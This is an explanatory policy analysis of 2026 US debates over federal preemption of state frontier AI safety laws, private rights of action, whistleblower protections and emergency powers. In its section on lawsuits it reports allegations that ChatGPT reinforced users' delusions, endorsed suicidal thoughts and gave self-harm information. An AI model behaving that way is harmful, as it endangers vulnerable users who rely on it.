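Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) discussed a separate bill. It would have placed a duty of care on AI developers, legally requiring them to take reasonable precautions against harm. It would also have let the federal government block releases and overridden state law. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week, but the talks had stalled by September 29.

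The senators also had to decide which body would test the models and whether the government should be able to block a release, so preemption alone is not to blame. These questions are hard to separate from preemption, because someone who gives up a state safety law will want to know who would check the models instead and what that body could do about a dangerous one. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private organizations for testing and on temporary emergency orders for dangerous models. A general power to block releases would go further, and the White House was already wary of strict requirements in June.

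### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed revisions that would turn the federal ceiling into a floor. For example, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop New York from changing its law to require developers to report every serious incident within 24 hours, but a floor would allow it.

A floor would also solve several of the bill's other problems. State laws would stay in force while federal officials wrote their rules, and Illinois could still regulate the company in the earlier example, which spent too little to count as large under federal law. If the federal thresholds became outdated, states could cover the models that fell below them. A floor would not protect every state law, though, because courts could still find that some conflicted with the federal act.

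The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, and it would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text and working with the committees that would handle the bill.

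Maloy's support shows that a floor can appeal to a Republican. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", a states' rights argument that other Republicans might accept. But the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors promoted their bill partly as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" when he introduced it. A floor would weaken that argument, and Obernolte spent months negotiating to get a Democrat to accept preemption.

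Developers also have a reason to prefer a ceiling, since it would protect them from stricter state laws in the future. A floor would burden them less in the short run, because the FRONTIER Act would in most respects require more of the largest developers than the three state laws do. A company that met the federal standard would already have done much of what the states require. The added burden of a floor would depend mainly on what further requirements states adopted.

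| Proposal | Main federal duties and powers | Trigger phrase | Floor or ceiling | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors | "Specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Ceiling | Three years for preemption and the auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same, with more duties for larger developers, plus emergency orders | "New substantive obligations" on developers, on three listed subjects | Ceiling on those subjects; a floor under Trahan's November revisions | None in the bill as introduced |
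| Senate talks (September) | A duty of care and a power to block releases | No agreed text | Would override state law | No agreed text |
| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and emergency powers | No bill text yet | Floor | No bill text yet |

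## Does the right to sue divide AI safety law as it divided privacy law?

The right to sue has caused little conflict over AI safety law so far. None of the three state frontier laws lets an injured person sue a developer for violating it, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized several parts of that bill, but not its lack of a right to sue. The conflict has shifted to how a federal AI law would affect the lawsuits people can already bring under ordinary state law.

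### Who can enforce the frontier laws

Under California's *SB 53*, only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, which also gives individuals no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's frontier law, *Public Act 104-0538*, explicitly states that it creates no private right of action. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and the absence of that right may be one reason.

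The FRONTIER Act would leave enforcement to the U.S. Attorney General and to state attorneys general who sign up to receive developers' reports. But the House text gives federal suits priority. While a federal case against a developer is pending, a state cannot sue that developer over the same violation, and any suit the state has already filed is put on hold. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a modest case and settle it.

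The bill does allow injured people one kind of suit, against the licensed verification organizations that check the largest developers. These organizations would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require, and an organization that had followed the federal rules could not be held liable. Some immunity may be necessary, since few firms would risk bankruptcy to audit someone else's model. But this immunity would leave the threat of losing a license as the main reason to do the job well.

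| | Who enforces it | Can injured people sue a developer under it? | Does it protect whistleblowers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general | No | Yes, and they can sue |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State attorney general | No | No |
| Illinois act | State attorney general | No | Yes, but they may have to sue under another law |
| FRONTIER Act | U.S. Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | No | No |

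Some AI laws and bills on everyday harms do include a right to sue. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies, among other things, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Hawley's support suggests the parties are less divided over private suits against AI companies than over private suits for privacy violations.

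### Why lawsuits do little about catastrophic risk

When a company takes someone's fingerprint without consent, the privacy violation has a victim right away. But if an AI developer skips the tests it promised in its safety framework and releases a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, nobody has an injury to sue over until somebody uses the model that way. After *TransUnion*, a federal court would almost certainly dismiss a claim for damages filed before then. Thousands of people would have grounds to sue after an attack, but that would be too late to prevent it. An attorney general could sue without waiting for one.

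The threat of those later suits might still make the developer careful, but only up to the amount it can lose. If a firm has $5 billion in assets and an accident with its model causes $50 billion in harm, the victims would recover at most 10% of their losses, even if they won every case.

Suppose also that a $100 million safety measure would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The measure would reduce the expected harm by 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, which is five times its cost. But it would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is half its cost.

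| | For everyone | For the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of cutting the risk by one percentage point | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the safety measure | $100 million | $100 million |
| Is it worth buying? | Yes | No |

The firm would still pay up to $50 million for the measure, or up to $25 million if it thought the victims had only an even chance of proving their case. A firm that expects large future profits has more to lose than its present assets, and the biggest developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so the problem is worst for a small company with a dangerous model.

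Compulsory insurance would help. If the firm had to carry $20 billion in coverage, it and its insurer would together have $25 billion at stake, and the measure would be worth $250 million to them. The insurer would have to understand the risk well enough to charge less for a safer model, which would be hard because no such accident has ever happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed another remedy, in which courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that the firm would pay for some of the risk while it still had the money.

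The FRONTIER Act has neither of these, but its fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues could change the calculation. If the firm had promised the safety measure in its framework and then omitted it for a year, it could owe $365 million even without an accident, well over the $100 million it saved. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million per violation, so the firm might still save money unless a court counted many separate violations. For catastrophic risks, a public enforcer with large fines can therefore do more than a private right of action, provided that someone discovers the violation and the attorney general is willing to sue.

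### Would a federal law block ordinary lawsuits?

People can already sue AI companies for negligence or for selling a defective product. An FAQ from Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the June draft, the Great American AI Act, would preserve common-law remedies, "including product liability claims". The FRONTIER Act does not mention common-law claims, but it protects generally applicable laws and "other requirements that do not target artificial intelligence developers". Negligence law does not target AI developers, so most claims should survive.

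The doubtful cases are those that resemble one of the bill's three preempted subjects, such as incident reporting. One example is the litigation over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Seven suits filed in April in federal court in San Francisco allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to report her, according to Michigan Public (2026). Later suits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities. OpenAI disputes this allegation (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

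If the FRONTIER Act were law, a developer facing a similar case could argue that a duty to report a user to the police is a new state rule on incident reporting. The bill defines incident reporting to include reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". In *Durnell*, the Roundup case, the Supreme Court treated a duty under tort law as a state "requirement", and the FRONTIER Act uses the same word. The families would probably defeat this argument, because the bill exempts generally applicable requirements and the pesticide statute in *Durnell* has no comparable exemption. But Congress could avoid the dispute by putting the June promise about common-law remedies into the bill.

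The White House's March framework would do more to protect developers. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* reports that the framework asks Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The Tumbler Ridge shooter was a third party, so if courts counted damages as a penalty, families in a similar case could lose their claims however badly the company had behaved.

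### Does existing law reach AI?

Just Security argues that exempting generally applicable law from preemption protects people much less than it seems to. AI companies tell legislators that new laws are unnecessary because existing ones already cover AI, but when they are sued under those laws, they tell courts that the laws do not apply. In the chatbot cases, they have argued that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law does not apply, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. If judges agreed, a federal law could preserve every negligence and product liability claim and injured people could still recover nothing.

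But at least one judge has rejected the companies' main argument. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The cases against OpenAI will be a bigger test. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued in 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against the company to proceed together in San Francisco (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability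 Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Adam's father had opposed combining the cases. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused them until a trial judge was assigned.

A federal case over a murder-suicide is proceeding separately. In April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). But Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains that he did not have to decide whether product liability law covers chatbots, because OpenAI had argued that the case was too similar to one in state court.

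On October 16 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

Eight state attorneys general, mostly Republicans, also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble ones that Meta settled in August. The attorneys general of Idaho and Kansas, who were among the eight, had opposed the 2025 attempt to preempt state AI laws.

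Even if some judges side with the companies, states could respond without singling out AI, for example by declaring that all software counts as a product. The FRONTIER Act would also spare some AI-specific state laws, including those that protect children. So Just Security's objection is stronger against the White House framework, which it was written about, than against the FRONTIER Act.

The case for a statutory right to sue is stronger for catastrophes than for chatbots. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, and it is unsettled whether a developer owes a legal duty to the victims of an attack that someone planned using its model. A state could make frontier developers liable by statute. The June draft might have blocked such a law as a regulation of AI development. The FRONTIER Act probably would not, because liability for harm is not one of the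 three subjects it preempts.

### Is following the rules a defense?

Developers could also seek protection from lawsuits without abolishing the right to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, and the bill set no minimum standard for the tests.

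In the earlier example, a firm that had been careless but not reckless could have met these conditions and owed nothing for a $50 billion accident. It would have lost the small incentive that lawsuits gave it to buy the safety measure. The frontier law that Illinois passed in July instead preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law".

That law and SB 53 do offer developers a more limited reward for following federal rules. California can let a developer satisfy the state's incident reporting rule by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Illinois can do the same for its whole act if the federal standard also requires outside audits. A developer that chooses this option but breaks the federal rule also violates state law. These provisions reduce duplicate paperwork without preemption, and they do not stop injured people from suing.

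The FRONTIER Act doesn't say whether compliance is a defense. Courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence that a company was careful, but not as proof. A favorable report from a developer's licensed verification organization might therefore persuade a jury. The developer could also argue, as Honda did in the airbag case, that a lawsuit would obstruct federal policy. That argument would be weaker here, because the bill sets no comparable policy on how to design a model.

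### Whistleblowers

An outsider usually can't tell whether a developer skipped an internal test, so enforcement depends heavily on employees. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does contain a private right of action here. A developer may not punish safety staff for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. The court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees and can block the punishment while the case continues.

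These rights belong only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not the rules that make it easier to sue. Its statement that the act creates no private right of action may prevent employees from suing under it. If so, they would have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act, which remains in force. New York legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees there can rely only on the state's general labor law.

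The Future of Privacy Forum noted that California and Illinois went further than the June federal draft by requiring large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting process. The FRONTIER Act dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. It would require federal officials to review incident reports from developers but would not require them to review reports from employees.

The bill could also weaken California's protections indirectly. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of SB 53, but the FRONTIER Act would preempt most of the duties whose violation they might report. SB 53 would protect an employee who reported a violation of the federal rules only if the violation also posed a specific and substantial danger. They could probably still sue under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of federal violations, but without SB 53's special terms.

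## How far does the comparison between privacy and AI safety hold?

Preemption is the main dispute that AI safety shares with privacy, since few people are fighting for a right to sue AI developers over catastrophic risks. The arguments on each side are familiar from the privacy debate. But a frontier AI law would regulate far fewer companies than a privacy law, the technology is changing faster, and the executive branch has already restricted an AI model without asking Congress.

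### What the two subjects have in common

California acted first on both privacy and AI safety, with a general privacy law in 2018 and a frontier AI law in 2025. Most states that later passed privacy laws followed Virginia's law, which is friendlier to business than California's. On AI, New York and Illinois stayed close to California's law, and Illinois added audits. House Republicans could promote their 2026 privacy bill as a version of what most states had already chosen, but supporters of a weak frontier AI bill could not make that argument.

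California also has a smaller stake in its AI law than in its privacy law. Voters strengthened the privacy law and created an agency that now lobbies to preserve it. SB 53, the AI law, is an ordinary statute with no agency of its own, so fewer officials would lose powers if Congress replaced it.

Many AI investors and executives want a single federal rule, as internet companies did. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes a network of political committees called Leading the Future that wants one federal law to override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A single rule could still be very light. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying in September that AI companies "can self-regulate".

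Defenders of state law fear that Congress will preempt it with a weak federal standard. Senator Cantwell said in 2022 that Congress could not do this on privacy. In September 2026, she took the same position on AI and called for independent testing. The fear that a federal privacy law would go out of date also extends to AI. Bullock worried that the June draft could lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework, since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

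### A few companies instead of millions

A comprehensive privacy law applies to most businesses that keep records on many customers, while the main duties in the state frontier AI laws fall on a few very large developers. A federal frontier bill therefore doesn't need the separate arrangements for banks, airlines and meatpackers that the Hollings bill needed. Its sponsors also have a weaker complaint about the cost of differing state laws, because companies of this size can afford to comply in three states.

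Regulators can also supervise an industry more closely when it has few companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. A federal agency could station inspectors at a few AI developers in the same way, whereas no privacy regulator could station them at every business with a customer list.

The market for AI models is also more clearly national. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a model costs a great deal to develop but relatively little to provide to each extra customer, and that developers sell much the same product everywhere. They think the case for uniform rules is stronger for model development than for uses such as evaluating mortgage applications, where states already know the local market.

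### Expertise and national security

The federal government has a larger advantage over the states in expertise on AI safety than it had on privacy. The FTC had about 40 people working on privacy in 2019, and California soon had its own privacy agency. But a government needs scientists and security experts to judge whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and federal agencies can recruit them more easily than states can.

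Bullock adds that the government should start building this kind of capacity before an emergency, because it takes a long time. The government has begun to do so. After Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House issued an executive order calling for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test what frontier models can do in a cyberattack before companies release them.

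This is a good argument for federal testing, but a weaker one for ending state rules, because a developer can send the same incident report to federal and California regulators. Federal officials also have to be willing to use their expertise. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system under the June draft, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

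### A president who can act alone

When Congress deadlocked over privacy, companies could usually continue as before. The medical privacy rules were an exception, but Congress had ordered the health department to write them. Congress had not ordered the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026.

On June 12, Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them to any foreign national, including its own employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic said it had to disable the latest versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers to comply. The Commerce Department later let it release the models to certain trusted partners, and lifted the controls on June 30 (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI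 models* (2026)). The letter, which the government had not published, had kept the public from using a leading AI model for more than two weeks.

The department's power to do this is doubtful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question is probably not a release. The user sees the answer but not the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

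The government's best reply involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If foreign companies can copy a model's abilities this way, access to the model starts to look like access to the technology. But the essay notes that the rules do not count sharing a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, as this kind of export. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to the original program, so the possibility of copying is not usually enough to make something an export of technology. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

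This power gives the president less reason to sign a federal law. In September, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call.

Internet companies mainly wanted a privacy law to protect them from the states, but AI developers also have reason to want protection from sudden federal orders. The FRONTIER Act would set time limits on emergency orders and let companies challenge the final ones in court. The sponsors of an AI bill can therefore offer developers something valuable even if the bill preempts less state law.

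### The cost of a fixed rule

A federal ceiling on AI safety would probably become outdated faster than one on privacy. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) pointed out that three years earlier OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. State law has changed quickly too. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote that three states were considering bills on the most advanced models. Ten months later, three states had enacted such laws.

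The faster technology changes, the sooner a new federal law can become weaker than state laws. Suppose, for illustration, that the federal law gives people protection worth 100, while state laws give them 80 and the states keep those laws up to date. If the federal law loses 2 points a year, it remains better than the state laws for ten years. If it loses 10 points a year, it remains better for only two, and a ceiling then leaves people worse off.

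A federal agency could slow the decline by updating the rules, though the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. States might also fail to keep up. The speed of change is a reason for caution about state laws too, because a premature rule can do lasting harm whichever government writes it. Bullock accepts this point but thinks the existing state laws impose little burden.

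### Companies that want regulation

Some developers support AI safety laws. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois frontier bill. Gage reports that Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that wants binding rules for frontier developers. By early November, political committees that favored AI safety rules or opposed the industry's influence had spent $44.4 million on the midterms, compared with $27.9 million from those aligned with Leading the Future.

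Technology companies supported privacy legislation too. Microsoft was asking for a federal law in 2005, and much of the industry supported the 2022 bill. But those companies wanted federal law to displace state laws, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic supported a new state law with outside audits. The two AI companies may have had selfish reasons, since large developers can bear costs that would hurt smaller rivals. Leading the Future's supporters argue that regulation protects established companies in this way.

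The split also makes it harder to negotiate with the industry as a single party. Brockman helped finance the campaign for preemption while his company backed the Illinois bill. A bill's sponsors who satisfy Anthropic may still face opposition from investors who want fewer rules.

### Public concern and the midterms

Politicians have suffered little for blocking privacy bills. Pelosi, Cantwell and Cruz each opposed one and then won their next election. Blocking AI bills could hurt politicians more. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters in November 2026 said AI and data centers were at least a major influence on their choice. Voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

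But that poll question combined AI with data centers, and much of the opposition to data centers concerns electricity bills and other local costs. Someone who votes against a data center may have no opinion on safety frameworks. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election concerned the cost of electricity, and called it relatively toothless. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. This doesn't necessarily contradict the poll, because an issue can be a major factor for many voters without changing which party they choose.

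The effect of the campaign money is also hard to judge. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, while all 11 candidates whom two groups attacked over their ties to the AI industry lost. Most of those candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. Public First's network supported candidates in both parties, but most of its Republicans lost, leaving it with fewer Republican allies in Congress than it had hoped for.

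The election's clearest effect is on the number of votes available. The morning after, Hashim estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first months of 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that the party was preparing many bills on AI and data centers. But any bill must survive a possible veto by a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. Hashim thinks Trump might sign one, partly because he expects AI companies to soften their opposition, though he admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

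### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Privacy is only one precedent, and an unusually discouraging one. Fu and Phillips-Robins examined several technologies on which Congress did override state law.

| Subject | Situation beforehand | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Military and civilian aircraft followed separate flight rules, and several collided | Put the airspace under one federal agency in 1958, and barred state rules on airline rates, routes and services in 1978 |
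| Car emissions | California had limits, and New York and Pennsylvania were considering them | Overrode state limits in 1967 but let California seek a waiver |
| Nutrition labels | Many states were considering labeling bills in the late 1980s | Set strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont required labels, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending | Barred state labeling rules and set a much weaker federal standard |

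Carmakers did not want a national standard at first. They opposed California's limits, then argued that the state was a special case that others did not need to follow. They changed their minds when other large states began to consider their own limits.

The food industry also acted when it feared that state rules would spread. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws on genetically modified food that would take effect if enough other states joined them. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law overriding it. Defenders of state AI laws could cite this as a case of a strong state rule being replaced by a weak federal one. But Vermont's rule was easier to criticize than a requirement to report dangerous AI incidents, because most experts thought genetically modified food posed no additional risk.

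The first Bush administration initially doubted that preemption was necessary for nutrition labels, but it came to support a national standard after legislators wrote tough rules and let states enforce them.

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from these cases that a deal is most likely after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. At that point, companies fear a growing set of state requirements more than a single federal rule, and states have less to give up.

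The finding is plausible, but it comes mostly from cases in which Congress acted. Good timing makes a deal easier but does not guarantee one, as data breach laws show. Most states had them by early 2009, and Congress still did not replace them.

AI safety now appears to be near the beginning of this period. The state laws are not entrenched, since only California's is in force and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. By contrast, when the House committee approved its privacy bill in 2022, Californians had been using their privacy rights for more than two years.

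The pressure from conflicting laws is still weak, though, because the three state laws differ so little. Companies mainly fear what the states might do next, as the food industry did after Vermont acted. That fear will grow if several more states pass frontier AI laws with different audit or reporting rules. But auditors and state officials also gain more reason each year to defend the laws they work with. The best time for a deal may therefore be the next two or three years, although those dates are a guess.

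### What different designs could settle

The dispute over preemption is about which existing state laws Congress should displace and whether states may pass stronger laws later. The second question is harder to settle because nobody knows what those later laws would contain.

One-to-one preemption deals with the first part. Bullock's 2025 article gives the example of a federal bill on transparency and whistleblowers that would displace only state rules on those two subjects. Groups that care about children's chatbots or biased hiring tools would then have less reason to oppose an AI safety bill. The FRONTIER Act came close to this approach and won over several critics of the June draft. But one-to-one preemption can still be a ceiling that stops states from improving on the federal rules later.

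A federal floor would settle the second part in the states' favor, since states could still pass stricter laws. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, compares this approach to the Clean Air Act, under which states submit plans that meet or exceed federal standards. He argues that it protects people if the federal government fails to act, and lets federal agencies learn from what states try. A floor would place little burden on frontier developers while state laws remain similar, but it wouldn't protect them from stricter ones. Sponsors would probably have to offer developers something else, such as the limits on emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

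A sunset gives each side part of what it wants. Companies get a uniform rule for a few years, and states regain their powers unless Congress renews the ceiling. The credit-reporting deadline of 2004 brought industry back to Congress, but three years is a long time in AI. Bullock suggested that two years might be short enough for Congress to learn from experience and adjust the division of power. A short sunset also has drawbacks. If a federal ceiling displaced the Illinois audits before they began, Congress would have to decide on renewal without knowing how the audits would have worked. Companies might offer little in exchange for only two years of certainty.

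A waiver for states that acted early would protect the laws most likely to have committed defenders. Carmakers adapted to two standards, and AI developers could probably do the same, since the three frontier laws are so similar. If Congress exempted the existing laws as written, they could become outdated. If states had to ask a federal agency before strengthening them, an administration hostile to AI regulation could refuse. States without a frontier law would also object that California, New York and Illinois had kept a power they lacked. Hung's version avoids that complaint by letting any state apply to test a new safeguard, as states can under Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes.

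Letting states enforce the federal rules addresses the fear that the federal government won't, which is reasonable when the secretary who would run the system has doubted the need for it. The nutrition law used this approach successfully, and the FRONTIER Act includes a version of it, although a pending federal suit would block a state suit over the same violation. However, state enforcement can't fix a weak rule, because state attorneys general can enforce only what the federal framework requires, even if that is just vague promises.

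Congress could also set itself a deadline and let an agency write the rules if it missed the date, as it did for medical privacy in the 1996 law HIPAA. This might help with technical questions, such as what an audit must cover, but it works less well for preemption. HIPAA left stricter state laws in place, so states risked little when the Department of Health and Human Services wrote the rules. If an AI agency could displace state laws, states would have to trust an administration they might not have chosen. Congress would also first have to pass a law setting the deadline.

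One-to-one preemption and state enforcement would therefore resolve the most disagreement while requiring few concessions from either side. Congress would still have to choose between a floor, which favors the states, and a sunset or a waiver, which would divide control over future rules. A permanent ceiling is the worst fit for AI, because Congress would be setting lasting limits on state power when it knows least about what the technology will do.

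### The case for leaving it to the states for now

Congress could also wait to see which state rules work, then copy them. In 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought some first federal steps on AI made sense, but also wrote that state experiments with transparency rules might be valuable in the near term. States have since begun several. California and New York set different deadlines for incident reports, so officials could compare the quality of the reports. Illinois will test whether auditors chosen and paid by developers find anything.

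Bullock supports this gradual approach with the history of electricity. In the 1880s, companies had to generate power within a few miles of their customers, so cities did most of the regulation. States began to take over in 1907. Congress did not step in until 1935, when power was crossing state lines and courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. A legislator who tried to divide these responsibilities in 1890 would have been guessing, because long-distance transmission had not yet changed the industry.

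A single federal regulator can also make mistakes on a national scale. Critics accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation more than safety requires. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn supporters of preemption that an AI agency could become a similar bottleneck.

The strongest reason for Congress not to wait is that states cannot do some of the work. They have no intelligence agencies to judge how useful a model would be in a cyberattack, and Illinois would struggle to write detailed audit standards for companies based in California. While Congress waits, the executive branch may also keep using powers meant for other purposes, as it did with Fable.

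But the case for state experiments is mainly a case against a federal ceiling. Congress could fund federal testing, require incident reports and set rules for emergency orders while leaving state laws alone. The change in Bullock's own views shows how quickly the case for doing nothing has weakened. In November 2025 he described existential risks from AI as still speculative and was in no hurry for broad preemption. By July 2026, after Mythos and the Fable order, he still opposed broad preemption but wrote that doing nothing indefinitely was "no longer a defensible course of action".
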